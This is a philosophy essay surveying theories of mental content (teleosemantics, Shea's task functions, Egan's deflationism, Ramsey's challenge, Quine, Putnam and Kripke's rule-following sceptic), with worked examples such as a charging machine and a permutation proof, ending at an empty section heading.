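Ruth Millikan starts from whatever uses a representation. Her theory depends on proper functions. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* defines a proper function as an effect that a device was selected to produce, whether by natural selection, learning, design or a similar process. Pumping blood is a proper function of the heart, and making a thumping noise is not, because pumping blood helped past hearts to proliferate.

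In the standard example, a honeybee returns from a source of nectar and dances, and other bees fly off in the direction and to the distance that match the dance. Shea imagines that two seconds of waggling straight up sends them 400 metres towards the sun. Such flights helped past colonies survive when there was nectar at that spot, so the dance represents that there is nectar there, and it is false if there is none. The bees don't have to understand the dance. Even the first dance ever performed at exactly 42.5 degrees to the vertical has a content, because selection favoured a rule that links every angle to a direction.

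Millikan's theory also allows a state to be wrong most of the time. The vervet's leopard state in the earlier example is usually a false alarm. If the monkey's stakes were like Karl's, climbing would still be worthwhile, so selection could favour monkeys that climb whenever the state occurs. The state would still be about leopards, because climbing saved the monkeys' ancestors only when there was a leopard. The chapter *Teleosemantics* treats the calls themselves similarly, counting a call as true when the hearers' response would help them survive.

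Karen Neander looks at what produces a state instead of what uses it. According to Shea, she holds that a state's content comes directly from the functions of the animal's parts. For example, part of a toad's visual system may have the function of responding to small, dark, moving objects, which helps the toad catch prey. Millikan would say that the toad's state represents food, because the toad's snapping succeeds only if it catches food. Neander would say that the state represents small, dark, moving objects, because the visual system has the function of detecting them.

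Biologists who watch bees foraging can see what the dances achieve now, but not that dancing spread because it achieved this in the past. Shea recommends drawing on ethology and comparative psychology, which provide evidence of what behaviour evolved to do. For bees, much of that evidence is behavioural, but the evolutionary history that fixes the content is not behaviour.

### A machine that finds its charger

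Shea agrees with Millikan that past success settles what counts as getting things right. But her theory needs an identifiable part of the system that receives representations and acts on them, and such parts are hard to find in a brain, where connections run forwards, backwards and sideways. Shea relies instead on a task that the whole system performs, which he calls a task function. The system must produce some outcome robustly, meaning across a range of inputs and conditions. Also, either evolution, learning or the outcome's contribution to an organism's survival must have stabilised that outcome, so that past successes help to explain why the system still produces it, or someone must have designed the system to produce it.

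On Shea's account, an inner state represents a condition if the state correlates with the condition and this correlation directly helps to explain how the system performs its task. Shea holds that a system can also represent things by exploiting a similarity of structure, as when relations between cells in a rat's brain mirror relations between places.

His simplest example is a machine that runs along a line until it reaches a charger, where it stops. One inner quantity, r, rises with the machine's distance from the start of the line. Another, t, matches the position of the charger, because recharging there in the past fixed its value. The machine computes the difference between them,

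δ = t − r,

and drives its wheels at a speed that depends on δ, stopping when δ is zero. If the charger is 10 metres along the line and the machine starts at 2 metres, δ is 8 at first and shrinks to zero as the machine arrives. If someone pushes the machine back to 4 metres, it sets off again. On Shea's account, r represents the machine's position and t represents the charger's, because those correlations explain how the machine gets there.

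Suppose a fault adds 3 to r, so that r = x + 3 when the machine is x metres along the line. Then δ = 10 − (x + 3) = 7 − x, and the machine stops at 7 metres. It fails to recharge because it misrepresents its own position. If the fault had lowered t from 10 to 7 instead, δ would also be 7 − x. The two faulty machines would behave the same way from every starting point, although one misrepresents its own position and the other misrepresents the charger's. An observer could tell them apart if the machines also stored the position of a second charger, because a faulty r would make a machine stop short of both chargers, while one faulty stored position would make it miss only one.

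Experiments on reaching use people's errors in a similar way. Shea describes people who put on prism goggles that shift everything they see by 15 degrees. At first they miss a target by nearly that much, but with practice they can touch it again. When they take the goggles off, they see the target normally but miss in the opposite direction, which is good evidence that practice changed something inside them. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, still correct a reach while making it but do not adapt to the goggles. This suggests that correcting a movement and learning from its failure depend on different mechanisms.

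Finding out which relation a system exploits can be harder. If a lamp at one end of the line makes the light fade steadily along it, r correlates with brightness as well as with position. Shea says r represents position, because an explanation in terms of brightness also has to mention that brightness correlates with position. He suggests checking such verdicts by strengthening or weakening each correlation and seeing which change affects success most. Moving the lamp would be one way to do this from outside. If the machine still reached the charger, its success would not depend on brightness.

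In a brain, the same check may require intervening on neural activity directly. Shea cites an experiment in which Katz and colleagues used a drug to knock out a signal in the lateral intraparietal area, which many researchers thought was important for the behaviour being studied, and the behaviour did not change. A correlation can therefore be real, and even relevant to the task, without the animal relying on it.

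### Constancy

Tyler Burge distinguishes perception from the mere registration of information by the senses. He describes perception as "a sensory capacity for objectified representation" (quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his *Origins of Objectivity*). He holds that a sensory state can represent something only if there is perceptual constancy, the ability to keep representing a property of a thing as the same while the stimulation from the thing varies.

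Size is a good example. The angle an object takes up at the eye is roughly its height divided by its distance. A cat 0.3 metres tall at 5 metres and a leopard 0.6 metres tall at 10 metres both take up 0.06 radians, or about 3.4 degrees. A monkey that responded only to this angle would treat the two animals alike. If it fled from leopards and ignored cats at many distances, even when they took up the same angle, that would be evidence of size constancy. Characteristic errors, such as fleeing from a cat when something made it look further away than it was, would add to this evidence.

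But constant behaviour doesn't always show that a state is about the distant thing. When the lighting changes, the ratio between the light from two neighbouring surfaces often stays nearly the same. An animal that picks ripe fruit at noon and at dusk could be responding to that ratio at its eye. *Visual Perception and the Emergence of Minimal Representation* also argues that a constancy mechanism makes error possible only if it belongs to a state the animal can use to deal successfully with its environment. This amendment brings Burge's requirement closer to Shea's. Shea notes that constancy has much the same effect as his robustness requirement, since both tie a state to something distant through many different stimuli.

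The theories therefore ask different things of behavioural evidence:

| Theory | What fixes the content | What behaviour can show | What behaviour leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | What an indicator indicated when learning recruited it | That the response depends on the tone, extends to similar tones and changes when the rewards change | Which inner state learning recruited, and because of which correlation |
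| Millikan | What the user of the state needs to be the case in order to succeed | When the response succeeds now, and whether it extends to new signals | Whether past successes under that condition explain why the response exists |
| Neander | What the state has the function of responding to | Which objects set off the response and which do not | Whether responding to those objects is the mechanism's function |
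| Shea | The relation that the system exploits in its task | Flexible success, and errors that spread in a particular pattern | Whether there are separate vehicles, which relation each exploits and what stabilised the task |
| Burge | What a capacity with perceptual constancy represents | A steady response to one property under varied stimulation | Whether the animal is tracking the property or some constant feature of the stimulation |

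### Whether success needs something that can be correct

Realists argue that we need contents to explain success. On their view, a rat can find its way back to food from several starting points and by several routes because it correctly represents its own position and the food's. If correctness explains success, there must be something that is correct. *Can a Theory of Content Rely on Selected Effect Functions?* makes this link between correctness and success central, and adds that calling a state "correct" in such cases describes it without saying what anyone ought to do. Interpretationists can accept that correct beliefs explain success without accepting that a particular inner state is correct, which is why the spread of errors matters so much to Shea.

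Perhaps we could leave correctness out of the explanation. When someone pulls a rifle's trigger, the trigger releases the firing pin, the pin ignites the charge and the bullet flies out. It adds nothing to say that the pin represents that someone has pulled the trigger. Shea agrees, and on his account the pin represents nothing. He thinks the rat is different because many sights can produce the same inner state, and that state can lead to food through many movements. An explanation that traced each chain of causes separately would miss what the chains have in common. This is Dennett's point about the Martians, applied to states inside the head.

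Salay (2021), in *How Reductive Analyses Are Confused and How to Fix Them*, replies that Shea compares his explanations with too weak a rival, a list of separate causal chains. Dynamical systems theory can explain goal-directed behaviour by describing how the variables of a whole system change together, without treating any of them as a representation. Even if Shea's explanations are better than a list of causal chains, they may not be better than dynamical explanations.

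Salay also thinks that Shea assumes what he sets out to show. Shea matches patterns in the rat's behaviour to mechanisms inside it, but he defines an algorithm as a way of processing representations, so the terms he uses for the match already assume content. Deflationists agree that the mechanisms are real and that describing them in terms of content is useful. In Salay's view, Shea gives them no reason to add that the mechanisms bear content. She also suspects that "content" has two meanings here, because a thought that lost its content would no longer be that thought, whereas a group of neurons could lose its supposed content and keep working.

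The charge of circularity is not convincing. We can describe everything that matters in the charger example without using the notion of content: r rises with distance, past recharging fixed t, the machine subtracts one from the other, and its earlier arrivals kept it running. Shea says he ties algorithms to representations only for convenience, and allows that operations on states without content can be algorithmic too. He also holds that content is fixed by the role of correlations in causal explanations, not by the role of contents in explaining behaviour. Someone with no concept of representation could therefore discover that r bears this relation to the machine's position, and the relation would hold even if nobody interpreted the machine.

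Salay's complaint about rivals is harder to answer. Shea accepts that some dynamical systems behave usefully without representing anything, but he points out that properties such as the frequency of an oscillation could be vehicles of representation. Researchers then have to investigate case by case whether an animal's behaviour depends on representations, and they will usually have to look inside the animal to find out.

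Even if an investigation succeeded, people could still disagree about what to call the relation it found. Shea says he is defining some technical terms and showing that they are useful. He doesn't claim to analyse the everyday notion of representation, and he sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious states as harder cases. A deflationist could accept that r correlates with position, that the machine exploits this correlation and that its history explains why it does so, and still say that calling r "correct" is only our way of describing those facts.

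## The view that content belongs to the explanation

Frances Egan has worked out the deflationist position in most detail, most recently in her book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025). On her view, an engineer who says that r stands for the charging machine's position makes the machine easier to understand, but doesn't report another fact about it. In her Brains Blog precis of the book, Egan denies that a state needs any special relation to what it is about. She holds that the same kind of state could have had a different content, or none, and that people always ascribe content for some purpose.

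### An adding machine

Egan explains the view with an adding machine in which gears connect two input wheels to an output wheel. Each wheel has a row of notches. If someone sets one input wheel to its second notch and the other to its third, the gears turn the output wheel to its fifth. The lowest level of description gives the exact positions of the metal. A mapping that Egan calls the realisation function groups these positions into the states that affect how the gears turn, so that every way of resting in the second notch counts as the same state. Egan calls these states vehicles. A second mapping, the interpretation function, assigns a number to each vehicle. The machine computes addition if some assignment of numbers makes all its movements correspond to correct sums.

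If we describe the machine without mentioning numbers, the gears still turn, and the second and third notches still produce the fifth. An engineer who described every movement would leave out none of the causes. But we would lose the short description that covers all the movements at once, and with it the possibility of a wrong answer. If a worn tooth lets the output wheel slip to the sixth notch, this is normal behaviour for worn metal, and it counts as a mistake about 2 + 3 only if the notches stand for numbers.

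Other numbers would fit too. If we read the kth notch as 2ᵏ instead of k, the same turn of the wheels gives 4 × 8 = 32, because 2² × 2³ = 2⁵, and the machine multiplies. For Egan, such a reading is justified if it captures the causal organisation behind the ability someone wants to explain. She sees "little point in asking whether the structures really represent specific vectors", and the same applies to the notches.

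In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir argues that this freedom causes trouble for Egan. He describes an electrical gate whose output voltage is high if either of its two inputs is high. If high voltage means "true", the gate computes OR. If low voltage means "true", the same gate computes AND, because its output is low only when both inputs are low. Shagrir then connects the gate to a mechanical arm in two different setups. In the first, the arm moves when something presses on either side of it, and in the second, only when something presses on both sides. OR explains the arm's movement in the first setup, and AND explains it in the second. Shagrir suggests that the difference lies in what the voltages represent, in which case content would help determine which function the gate computes. Egan replies, in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, that the difference is purely causal and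 lies in the voltages the gate receives. That seems right about the arm, since an electrician could predict its movements from a wiring diagram, but nobody could tell which function the gate computes by examining the gate alone.

### What the gloss adds

Egan separates mathematical content, the inputs and outputs of the function a mechanism computes, from cognitive content, which concerns things such as flies, edges and cups and is what people usually have in mind when they ask what a state is about. On one model she cites, the brain guides a reaching hand by subtracting one vector from another. Suppose a cup is 40 centimetres in front of someone and 10 to the right, and her hand is 15 in front and 30 to the right. Then (40, 10) − (15, 30) = (25, −20), so the hand has to move 25 centimetres forwards and 20 to the left. The same subtraction could steer a ship towards a buoy. It concerns hands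 and cups only because of where the brain performs it and what the results control.

Egan's "theory proper" of reaching covers the function, the steps and structures that compute it, and facts about the surroundings, such as that a certain neural state reliably varies with the cup's position. She argues that this is enough to explain why the hand reaches the cup. Saying that the state represents the cup adds a "gloss", an informal description that connects the computation with the ability researchers set out to explain, such as knowing where the cup is. A gloss can also guide research, as when a vision scientist calls an undiscovered structure an "edge" and then looks for whatever does that job.

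Researchers also choose the content partly to suit their purpose. The state that makes a frog flick out its tongue correlates with flies, frog food and small dark moving things. A biologist who studies the frog's place in its habitat may say that the state represents a fly, while one who studies how its visual system works may prefer "small dark moving thing". If the frog snaps at a black pellet thrown past it, it has made a mistake on the first description but not on the second. Millikan and Neander think there is a right answer about what the state represents. Egan holds that the two biologists are explaining different things, and that a state is accurate or inaccurate only relative to a gloss.

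If she is right, behaviour can still show that an ascription is apt. We can't justify saying that the frog's state represents share prices, because nothing the frog does varies with them. Observation can also show which of several apt ascriptions best suits a particular enquiry. But once an observer knows everything that triggers the tongue, what happens inside the frog and what the frog gains, there is no further fact about what the state really refers to for better evidence to reveal.

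This view resembles what interpretationists say about beliefs, but Egan rejects the comparison because her vehicles have their effects whether or not anyone interprets them. She also holds that a theory posits representations only if it identifies vehicles. By that standard, the number z that Smolin and Wilder inferred from language models' answers is not yet a representation, however well it predicts those answers.

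### Ramsey's challenge

In *Representation Reconsidered* (Ramsey, 2007), William Ramsey sets the "job description challenge", which requires anyone who calls a state a representation to explain how it serves as one in the system. The state's content has to matter to what the state does. Otherwise the state is only a relay, like a rifle's firing pin. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, cites Ramsey's point that the immune system reliably reacts to infections, though nobody would say that its job is to represent them.

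Ramsey compares two driverless toy cars that have to get round the same S-shaped bend. One has rods at its sides, and when the wall pushes a rod in, the steering wheel turns away from the wall. The rods fail the challenge because each only transmits a push. The other car has a rudder that runs along a groove shaped like the bend, and the front wheels turn with the rudder. The groove meets the challenge because the car succeeds only if the groove matches the bend, much as a driver with a map succeeds only if the map matches the road.

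Both cars get through, so an observer who saw only this bend might not be able to tell them apart. On a track with a different bend, the rods would probably still keep the first car off the walls, but the groove would steer the second into them. The car with the representation is therefore less adaptable, and its crash suggests that it was following a map. Egan doubts that we can learn much about minds from the groove. She mentions Tonneau's objection that, by Ramsey's standard, a key represents a lock.

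Ramsey puts many of the brain's supposed representations, including cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges, in the same class as the rods. Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, objects that such a cell can also be part of a larger model. If the rest of the brain uses the cell's firing as a stand-in for an edge when working out what is in front of the animal, the content helps to explain the animal's success. This is a good objection, and it means researchers have to find out what the rest of the system does with a state before they can say whether it passes.

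*A role for representations in inflexible behavior* argues that even a state that links a single input to a single output can be a representation. It proposes interfering with the information such a state carries without changing its causal role. For example, researchers might make a cell in a moth's ear fire at random, while its firing still made the moth swerve. If bats then caught more moths, the moths' safety must have depended on the information. But a rifle whose firing pin struck at random would also be useless, and the pin represents nothing. The experiment would show only that the correlation between the cell's firing and the presence of bats matters, and Ramsey asks for more than that.

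Egan rejects Ramsey's demand. In her view, "content doesn’t causally explain anything". A successful explanation of representation should end in what look like mere relays, just as biochemistry explained life without appealing to a vital force.

### Why some descriptions work and others fail

If content is only a way of describing a mechanism, it may be hard to see why some descriptions work much better than others. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, points out that when we ascribe to someone the belief that it is raining, we pick out the state that produces rain-related behaviour, and not one that produces uncontrollable laughter. A realist can say that this works because the person has a state that represents rain. Egan compares ascribing a belief to giving a temperature. Saying that a room is at 20°C places it on a scale without implying that the room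 contains a number. Orlandi finds the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit more arbitrary than the choice of which belief to ascribe.

The comparison can still hold, because although the choice of scale is arbitrary, once we have chosen Celsius it isn't up to us whether the room is at 20 or 30 degrees. Choosing between "it is raining" and "it is sunny" is like choosing between 20 and 30, while choosing between "fly" and "small dark moving thing" is more like choosing a scale. Egan can therefore say that good ascriptions work because they fit real correlations and causes, and that several contents sometimes fit these equally well. But as Orlandi says, failing to settle exactly what a toad's neurons represent would not show that they represent nothing.

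Shea thinks that the causal facts narrow the choice much further. He prefers "fly" to "little black thing" for the same reason that he prefers position to brightness in the charging machine. Frogs kept their habit of snapping because it got them flies, which were nourishing, but not because they were black. In *Content is pragmatic*, Egan objects that Shea's account gets a definite content only by appealing to pragmatic considerations. Shea replies that what caused the habit to persist doesn't depend on anybody's interests. He is right about that, though a deflationist can still ask why those causes, rather than the ones that set off the frog's visual cells, should decide what the state is about.

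Shea's stronger point is that correlations alone don't determine which outcomes count as success. A frog's snapping may reliably fill its stomach and also reliably ripple the pond. Egan starts with an ability that the researcher wants to explain, so the researcher has already decided what counts as success, whereas Shea derives it from the frog's history.

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, disputes Egan's claim that scientists tell inner states apart by the functions those states compute and not by their content. His evidence is a study of macaques by Chang and Tsao, who described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as skin texture. Their model of a face cell multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. With just one number of each kind, a face might be (3, 1). A shape cell with weights (2, 0) would respond with 6,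 and an appearance cell with weights (0, 2) with 2. Both cells compute the same kind of function, so Heemskerk concludes that Chang and Tsao distinguish them by their content.

Egan could reply that the cells have different weights and respond to different features. Her theory proper already includes these facts. Heemskerk argues that such correlations are too common to explain anything by themselves, and that only information that later stages of the brain can decode should count as content. This restriction is useful, but what later stages can decode is one more causal fact, and a deflationist can accept that fact without calling it content.

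### The describer's own thoughts

A biologist who says that a frog's state represents a fly is thinking about flies. Egan applies her account to everyday thought as well as to science, so the biologist's thought also has its content only relative to a gloss. Whoever supplies that gloss is thinking too, so their thought needs a further gloss. Egan can reply that the causal processes in the biologist's brain go on without any gloss, as a river has a temperature without a thermometer. But the biologist also believes Egan's theory proper, and it is hard to accept that even this belief is accurate only relative to somebody's purposes.

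Difficulties like this make the position look unstable. Neander (2015), in *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, suspects that under pressure it turns into dualism, eliminativism or the naturalism it was meant to replace. Ramsey (2021), in *Defending Representation Realism*, similarly argues that deflationists either misdescribe scientific practice or end up as realists or eliminativists.

One way to stop the regress is to deflate only the content that scientists ascribe to mechanisms. In *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, Chirimuuta argues that scientific explanation deals only in causes from the start, so its failure to find meaning doesn't show that our own thoughts lack it. Egan responds in *Author’s Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta* that nobody has to choose between the scientific and the everyday picture, and that we use everyday talk of beliefs both to identify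 the causes of behaviour and to judge whether it is rational. This reply defends the everyday practice, but it doesn't settle whether the biologist's thought is about flies in a sense in which the frog's state is not.

### Scientists' ascriptions as a test

In 2017, Neander proposed testing theories of content against what scientists say and counting agreement as support. *No Evidential Test for Naturalistic Theories of Content*, a 2026 conference paper, sets out what this would require. Scientists would have to be reliable about content and ascribe the same content in the same circumstances. Their ascriptions would also have to be independent of the theory under test.

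Studies of the A2 cell in the moth's auditory system ascribe content to it less consistently. One mentions bats' echolocation calls, another the risk of predation by bats, and a third ultrasound. All three researchers who wrote the predation study also worked on the ultrasound study, so the disagreement isn't between rival camps. Egan would expect the two to differ, since the predation study modelled how moths escape and the ultrasound study measured what their ears are tuned to. But loose wording would produce the same variety.

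Philosophers can instead work out which content a scientific explanation needs, whatever words the scientists use. Biologists, for example, explain how a toad detects prey by citing its T5-2 neurons, which respond to worm-like stimuli. Neander concluded from this explanation that the neurons represent worm-like stimuli and not prey. As the conference paper points out, her conclusion follows only if a state must be causally sensitive to whatever it represents. That premise comes from her theory and not from the biology, so the toad case cannot confirm the theory.

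Egan's own readings of science face a similar problem. William Bechtel objects that researchers who study place cells, which fire when a rat is in a particular spot, are trying to find out what the cells represent. Egan replies that they are trying to find out what the cells respond to and how the firing guides the rat. Mace and Roskies add in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* that researchers find vehicles by guessing what they represent. Egan answers in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* that a guess can help to discover a structure without being part of the finished theory. Both replies are reasonable, but they assume Egan's distinction between theory and gloss, just as Neander's reading of the toad assumes her own view of content.

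A science whose finished explanations failed without reference to accuracy would be better evidence against Egan. The conference paper suggests that mainstream psychology may be such a science, because psychologists routinely explain perception in terms of the conditions under which it is accurate. Egan responds to a similar argument about Bayesian models of perception by saying that these models don't yet identify the inner structures that produce perception, so it is too early to tell whether content will still be needed once they do.

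## The view that behaviour never settles reference

On Egan's view, a frog's state can have more than one apt content because biologists have more than one purpose. W. V. Quine reached a more sweeping conclusion about people by asking how a linguist could translate a language that no outsider has ever learned.

In Quine's *Word and Object* (1960), a linguist hears someone say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past and guesses that it means "There's a rabbit". To test the guess, she asks speakers "Gavagai?" on other occasions and notes whether they agree. She also has to guess which of their words or gestures mean yes, but she can check this too, because a speaker will assent to a sentence in any circumstances in which he would volunteer it (Quine, *Pursuit of Truth*, 1992).

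Suppose the speakers say yes whenever a rabbit is in view and no otherwise. The linguist then knows how to translate the sentence, but she doesn't know what the word "gavagai" refers to. It might refer to rabbits, to undetached rabbit parts (such as an ear still on its rabbit), or to brief stages in a rabbit's life. Whenever one of these is in view, the others are too, so the speakers' answers don't show which one the word refers to. Pointing doesn't either, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of it and at its present stage.

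The linguist could point at the ear, then at the foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A yes would suggest that "gavagai" refers to the whole animal, because an ear and a foot are different parts. But to ask the question, she must already have translated the local words for "is the same as". If those words mean "belongs to the same animal as", the speakers will say yes even if "gavagai" refers to parts.

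In "Ontological Relativity", Quine gave what he took to be a real example from Japanese. To say "five oxen", a speaker uses a numeral, a classifier and a noun. One grammarian may attach the classifier to the numeral, as a special form of "five" for counting animals, so that the noun refers to individual oxen. Another may attach it to the noun, so that the noun refers to cattle in bulk and the classifier turns it into "head of cattle". Both translate the whole phrase as "five oxen".

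Quine considers this indeterminacy of reference indisputable, but he distinguishes it from a stronger and more controversial thesis about whole sentences. According to that thesis, two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers do and still translate the same sentence in ways that aren't interchangeable. Gerald Massey constructed an example in which the second manual gives every sentence the opposite meaning, swaps "and" with "or", and treats everyone who seems to assert something as denying it. A person who denies that it isn't raining behaves just like one who asserts that it is. Quine objects that nothing justifies treating the sentences people volunteer as denials, and his argument about reference doesn't depend on doing so.

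### A proof with three objects

Rabbit parts are in the same place as rabbits, but Quine's more general argument doesn't require the old and new referents to share a location. It uses what he calls proxy functions, which pair each object with exactly one proxy. The interpreter makes every name stand for the proxy of its old bearer, and makes every predicate true of the proxies of the things it used to be true of. In one of Quine's examples, "Tabitha" designates the whole cosmos except the cat it used to name.

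In the simplest cases, the proxies are the same objects in a different order. Take the toy language that contained "Asa runs", and suppose the world contains only Asa, Beth and Cal. Only Asa and Beth run. Asa sees only Beth, Cal sees only Asa, and Beth sees no one. Let f be the permutation that sends Asa to Beth, Beth to Cal and Cal to Asa.

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
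|---|---|---|
| "Asa" | Asa | Beth |
| "Beth" | Beth | Cal |
| "Cal" | Cal | Asa |
| "runs" | true of Asa and Beth | true of Beth and Cal |
| "sees" | true of Asa with Beth, and Cal with Asa | true of Beth with Cal, and Asa with Beth |

"Asa runs" is still true, because "Asa" now refers to Beth, and "runs" is true of Beth. "Cal runs" is still false, because "Cal" now refers to Asa, and "runs" is no longer true of Asa. "Cal sees Asa" is still true, because it is now about Asa and Beth, in that order, which is one of the two pairs in the last row. "Beth sees Asa" is still false, because it is now about Cal and Beth, in that order, which is not one of those pairs.

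To prove that every sentence of the language keeps its truth value, let r(n) be what a name n usually refers to, and let E be the set of things that a predicate P is usually true of. On the permuted interpretation, n refers to f(r(n)), and P is true of exactly the members of f[E], the set of images under f of the members of E.

1. The simple sentence "n is P" is true on the permuted interpretation if and only if f(r(n)) is in f[E]. Since f never sends two objects to the same place, this holds if and only if r(n) is in E, which is what makes the sentence true on the usual interpretation. The same reasoning covers pairs.
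2. Two names refer to the same object after the permutation if and only if they did before, so "is identical to" can keep its ordinary meaning.
3. The truth value of a sentence built with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on the truth values of its parts, which haven't changed.
4. An object d satisfies a condition on the usual interpretation if and only if f(d) satisfies it on the permuted one. Every object is the image of some object, so "something runs" and "everything runs" keep their truth values too.

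Three objects have 3! = 6 permutations, one of which leaves everything in place, so there are five rivals to the usual interpretation. With ten objects, there are 3,628,799.

Further observation will not rule out the permuted interpretation if it defines "runs" by a rule instead of a list of who is running, which would be out of date tomorrow. The rule makes "runs" true of the image of whatever is running. On this interpretation "Asa" refers to Beth, who is Asa's image, so "Asa runs" is true exactly when Asa is running. The two interpretations therefore agree in every possible situation, including ones that never arise. The interpreter could reject the earlier theory on which "Asa" refers to Beth only because that theory left "runs" with its usual meaning.

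An interpreter can do the same to inner states. In Shea's charging machine, r stands for the machine's position and t for the charger's, and the wheels stop when the two are equal. Suppose r instead stands for the point three metres beyond the machine, and t for the point three metres beyond the charger. When the machine is at 2 metres and the charger at 10, the states stand for the points at 5 and 13. The difference is still 8, and the two points coincide exactly when the machine reaches the charger. Looking inside the machine doesn't by itself decide between the readings, because r is correlated as closely with the machine's position as with the point three metres beyond it.

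### Putnam's model-theoretic argument

The permutation proof starts from one interpretation and produces others that make the same sentences true. Putnam (1977), in *Realism and Reason*, starts from a theory alone and constructs an interpretation that makes it true. His target is "metaphysical realism", on which even a theory that passed every test we could set might be false. The argument goes as follows:

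1. Take an ideal theory, which is consistent, agrees with every observation and implies that there are infinitely many things.
2. By a theorem of logic, such a theory has models of every infinite size. A model is a collection of objects, with relations among them, that makes the theory true. Choose one with exactly as many objects as the world has.
3. Pair the objects in the model one to one with the things in the world.
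4. Let each predicate be true of the things whose partners it is true of in the model. The theory is now true of the world.

In the three-object world, Asa and Beth run and Cal doesn't. If someone believed the reverse, we could make her beliefs true by letting "runs" be true of Cal alone. This reading fits badly with what she would say on watching them run, so Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, also requires interpretations to respect observation. He first fixes what words such as "red" and "touches" are true of among observable things, so that only the rest, such as the reference of "electron", can be reinterpreted. He then considers an ideal theory that only has to predict our sensations correctly. Under this weaker requirement, even "cat" and "dog" refer to different things in different models.

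Putnam's argument threatens the possibility of misrepresentation more directly than Quine's does. A false belief stays false when an interpreter permutes the objects, as in Quine's argument, but Putnam's construction can make it true. If only consistency and fit with observation limited what an agent's states could be about, an agent with consistent beliefs and successful predictions could not be wrong about anything.

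Putnam also applies the argument to the brain. Some cognitive scientists suppose that the brain computes in an inner language, "mentalese". A program for using this language refers only to what is inside the computer. If the brain's understanding consists only in running the program, nothing settles which outside things a mentalese predicate is true of. In that case, a realist who looks for vehicles inside the head will find only more signs that need interpretation.

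In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), David Lewis recalls a malicious joke about a philosopher who dismisses a counterexample by saying that his critic has misinterpreted him, because he intended there to be no counterexamples. The joke shows what is wrong with Putnam's construction. Someone's wish to be right can't be the only thing that determines what her words refer to, but the joke doesn't show what else determines it.

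### Kripke's sceptic

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a related problem about arithmetic. Suppose that Jones has never added a number as large as 57. When someone asks her for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus", which Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, writes as follows:

x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

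If the sceptic is right, Jones should have answered 5 to be consistent with what she meant before. Every sum she had done before fits both functions. She may reply that she learned a general method, such as putting two heaps of marbles together and counting the result. But her past use of "count" also fits a different rule, which is to count in the usual way unless one of the heaps has 57 or more marbles, and in that case to answer 5.

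Jones was presumably disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked, and this disposition seems to rule out quus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out three problems with appealing to dispositions. First, some numbers are so long that Jones would die before she could take them in, so she has no disposition to add them. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers. Second, people are also disposed to make mistakes. If Smith always forgets to carry and says that 19 + 19 is 28, his dispositions fit a function on which 28 is correct, although we want to say that he is adding badly. Third, a disposition concerns what Jones would say, but the sceptic asked what she should say. Philosophers disagree about whether this last point adds a separate requirement.

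Simon Blackburn answers the first problem by comparing Jones to a glass. A fragile glass would break on Alpha Centauri, though nobody could get it there intact. Similarly, Jones might have an extended disposition to give the sum of numbers she will never reach. Paul Boghossian replies that the glass could still be the same sort of glass on Alpha Centauri, whereas Jones might need a brain the size of the universe to add very large numbers. We could learn little about her present dispositions from what she would say with such a brain.

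Jared Warren handles mistakes by counting only the answers Jones would overwhelmingly tend to give when she is clear-headed, and not drunk or exhausted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a person who meant quus and reliably got it wrong would have the same tendency. The objection isn't decisive, because Warren thinks meaning addition consists in having that tendency, so he can deny that such a person is possible. Very large numbers are a harder problem for his account.

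History doesn't obviously help, because Jones's training also stopped at some number. Millikan's account of bee dances faces the same difficulty, because many rules give the same result for every angle at which bees have danced so far.

The sceptic's challenge differs from the permutation proof because plus and quus give different answers to the same question. If Jones calmly answers 125, her answer is at least some evidence against the original version of quus. No answer she could give would count against a permuted interpretation, because it makes the same sentences true.

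### Whether there is a fact to know

Quine concludes from these arguments that there is no fact about whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits or to rabbit parts, rather than a fact that the linguist can never discover. He thinks that meanings have "nothing to them" beyond what translators' fumbling procedures can deliver. Kripke's sceptic also denies that there is a fact about what Jones means. She grants Jones a perfect memory and access to all the facts about Jones's own mind and behaviour, so if Jones can't find what made her mean plus, ignorance isn't the reason. Kripke calls the idea that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable". On Wittgenstein's behalf, he suggests that a community's agreement can entitle its members to say that Jones means addition, even if no fact about Jones makes it so.

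If two interpretations fit all the behaviour, one could still be uniquely correct if something other than behaviour could make it so. Quine accepts that nothing else could, for much the same reason as Davidson: people learn a language from behaviour that others can observe. He says linguists therefore have no choice but to be behaviourists.

Quine's argument shows what evidence learners have, but it doesn't show that there is nothing more to what they learn. A child learns who her grandmother is from what people tell her, but their saying so isn't what makes the woman her grandmother. Learners might also share an inborn tendency to take words to refer to whole animals. Quine himself traces our belief in bodies to innate standards of similarity. He could still ask what makes this tendency one of referring to rabbits rather than to their proxies, and the answer can't be that it produces the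 right behaviour.

The claim that there is no fact about what words refer to is also hard to accept. Scott Soames believes that his son Brian often referred with affection to his pet rabbit Bigwig, and he argues that nobody could accept such a belief as true if Quine were right. Quine softens this consequence by making reference relative to a translation manual. If we take our own language at face value, "rabbit" denotes rabbits, "whatever they are". Soames can then say that Brian referred to Bigwig, as long as he interprets Brian's words as he does his own. But Soames's original belief was about Brian and the rabbit, and it didn't seem to depend on anyone's choice of manual.

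### Predicates, natural properties and causes

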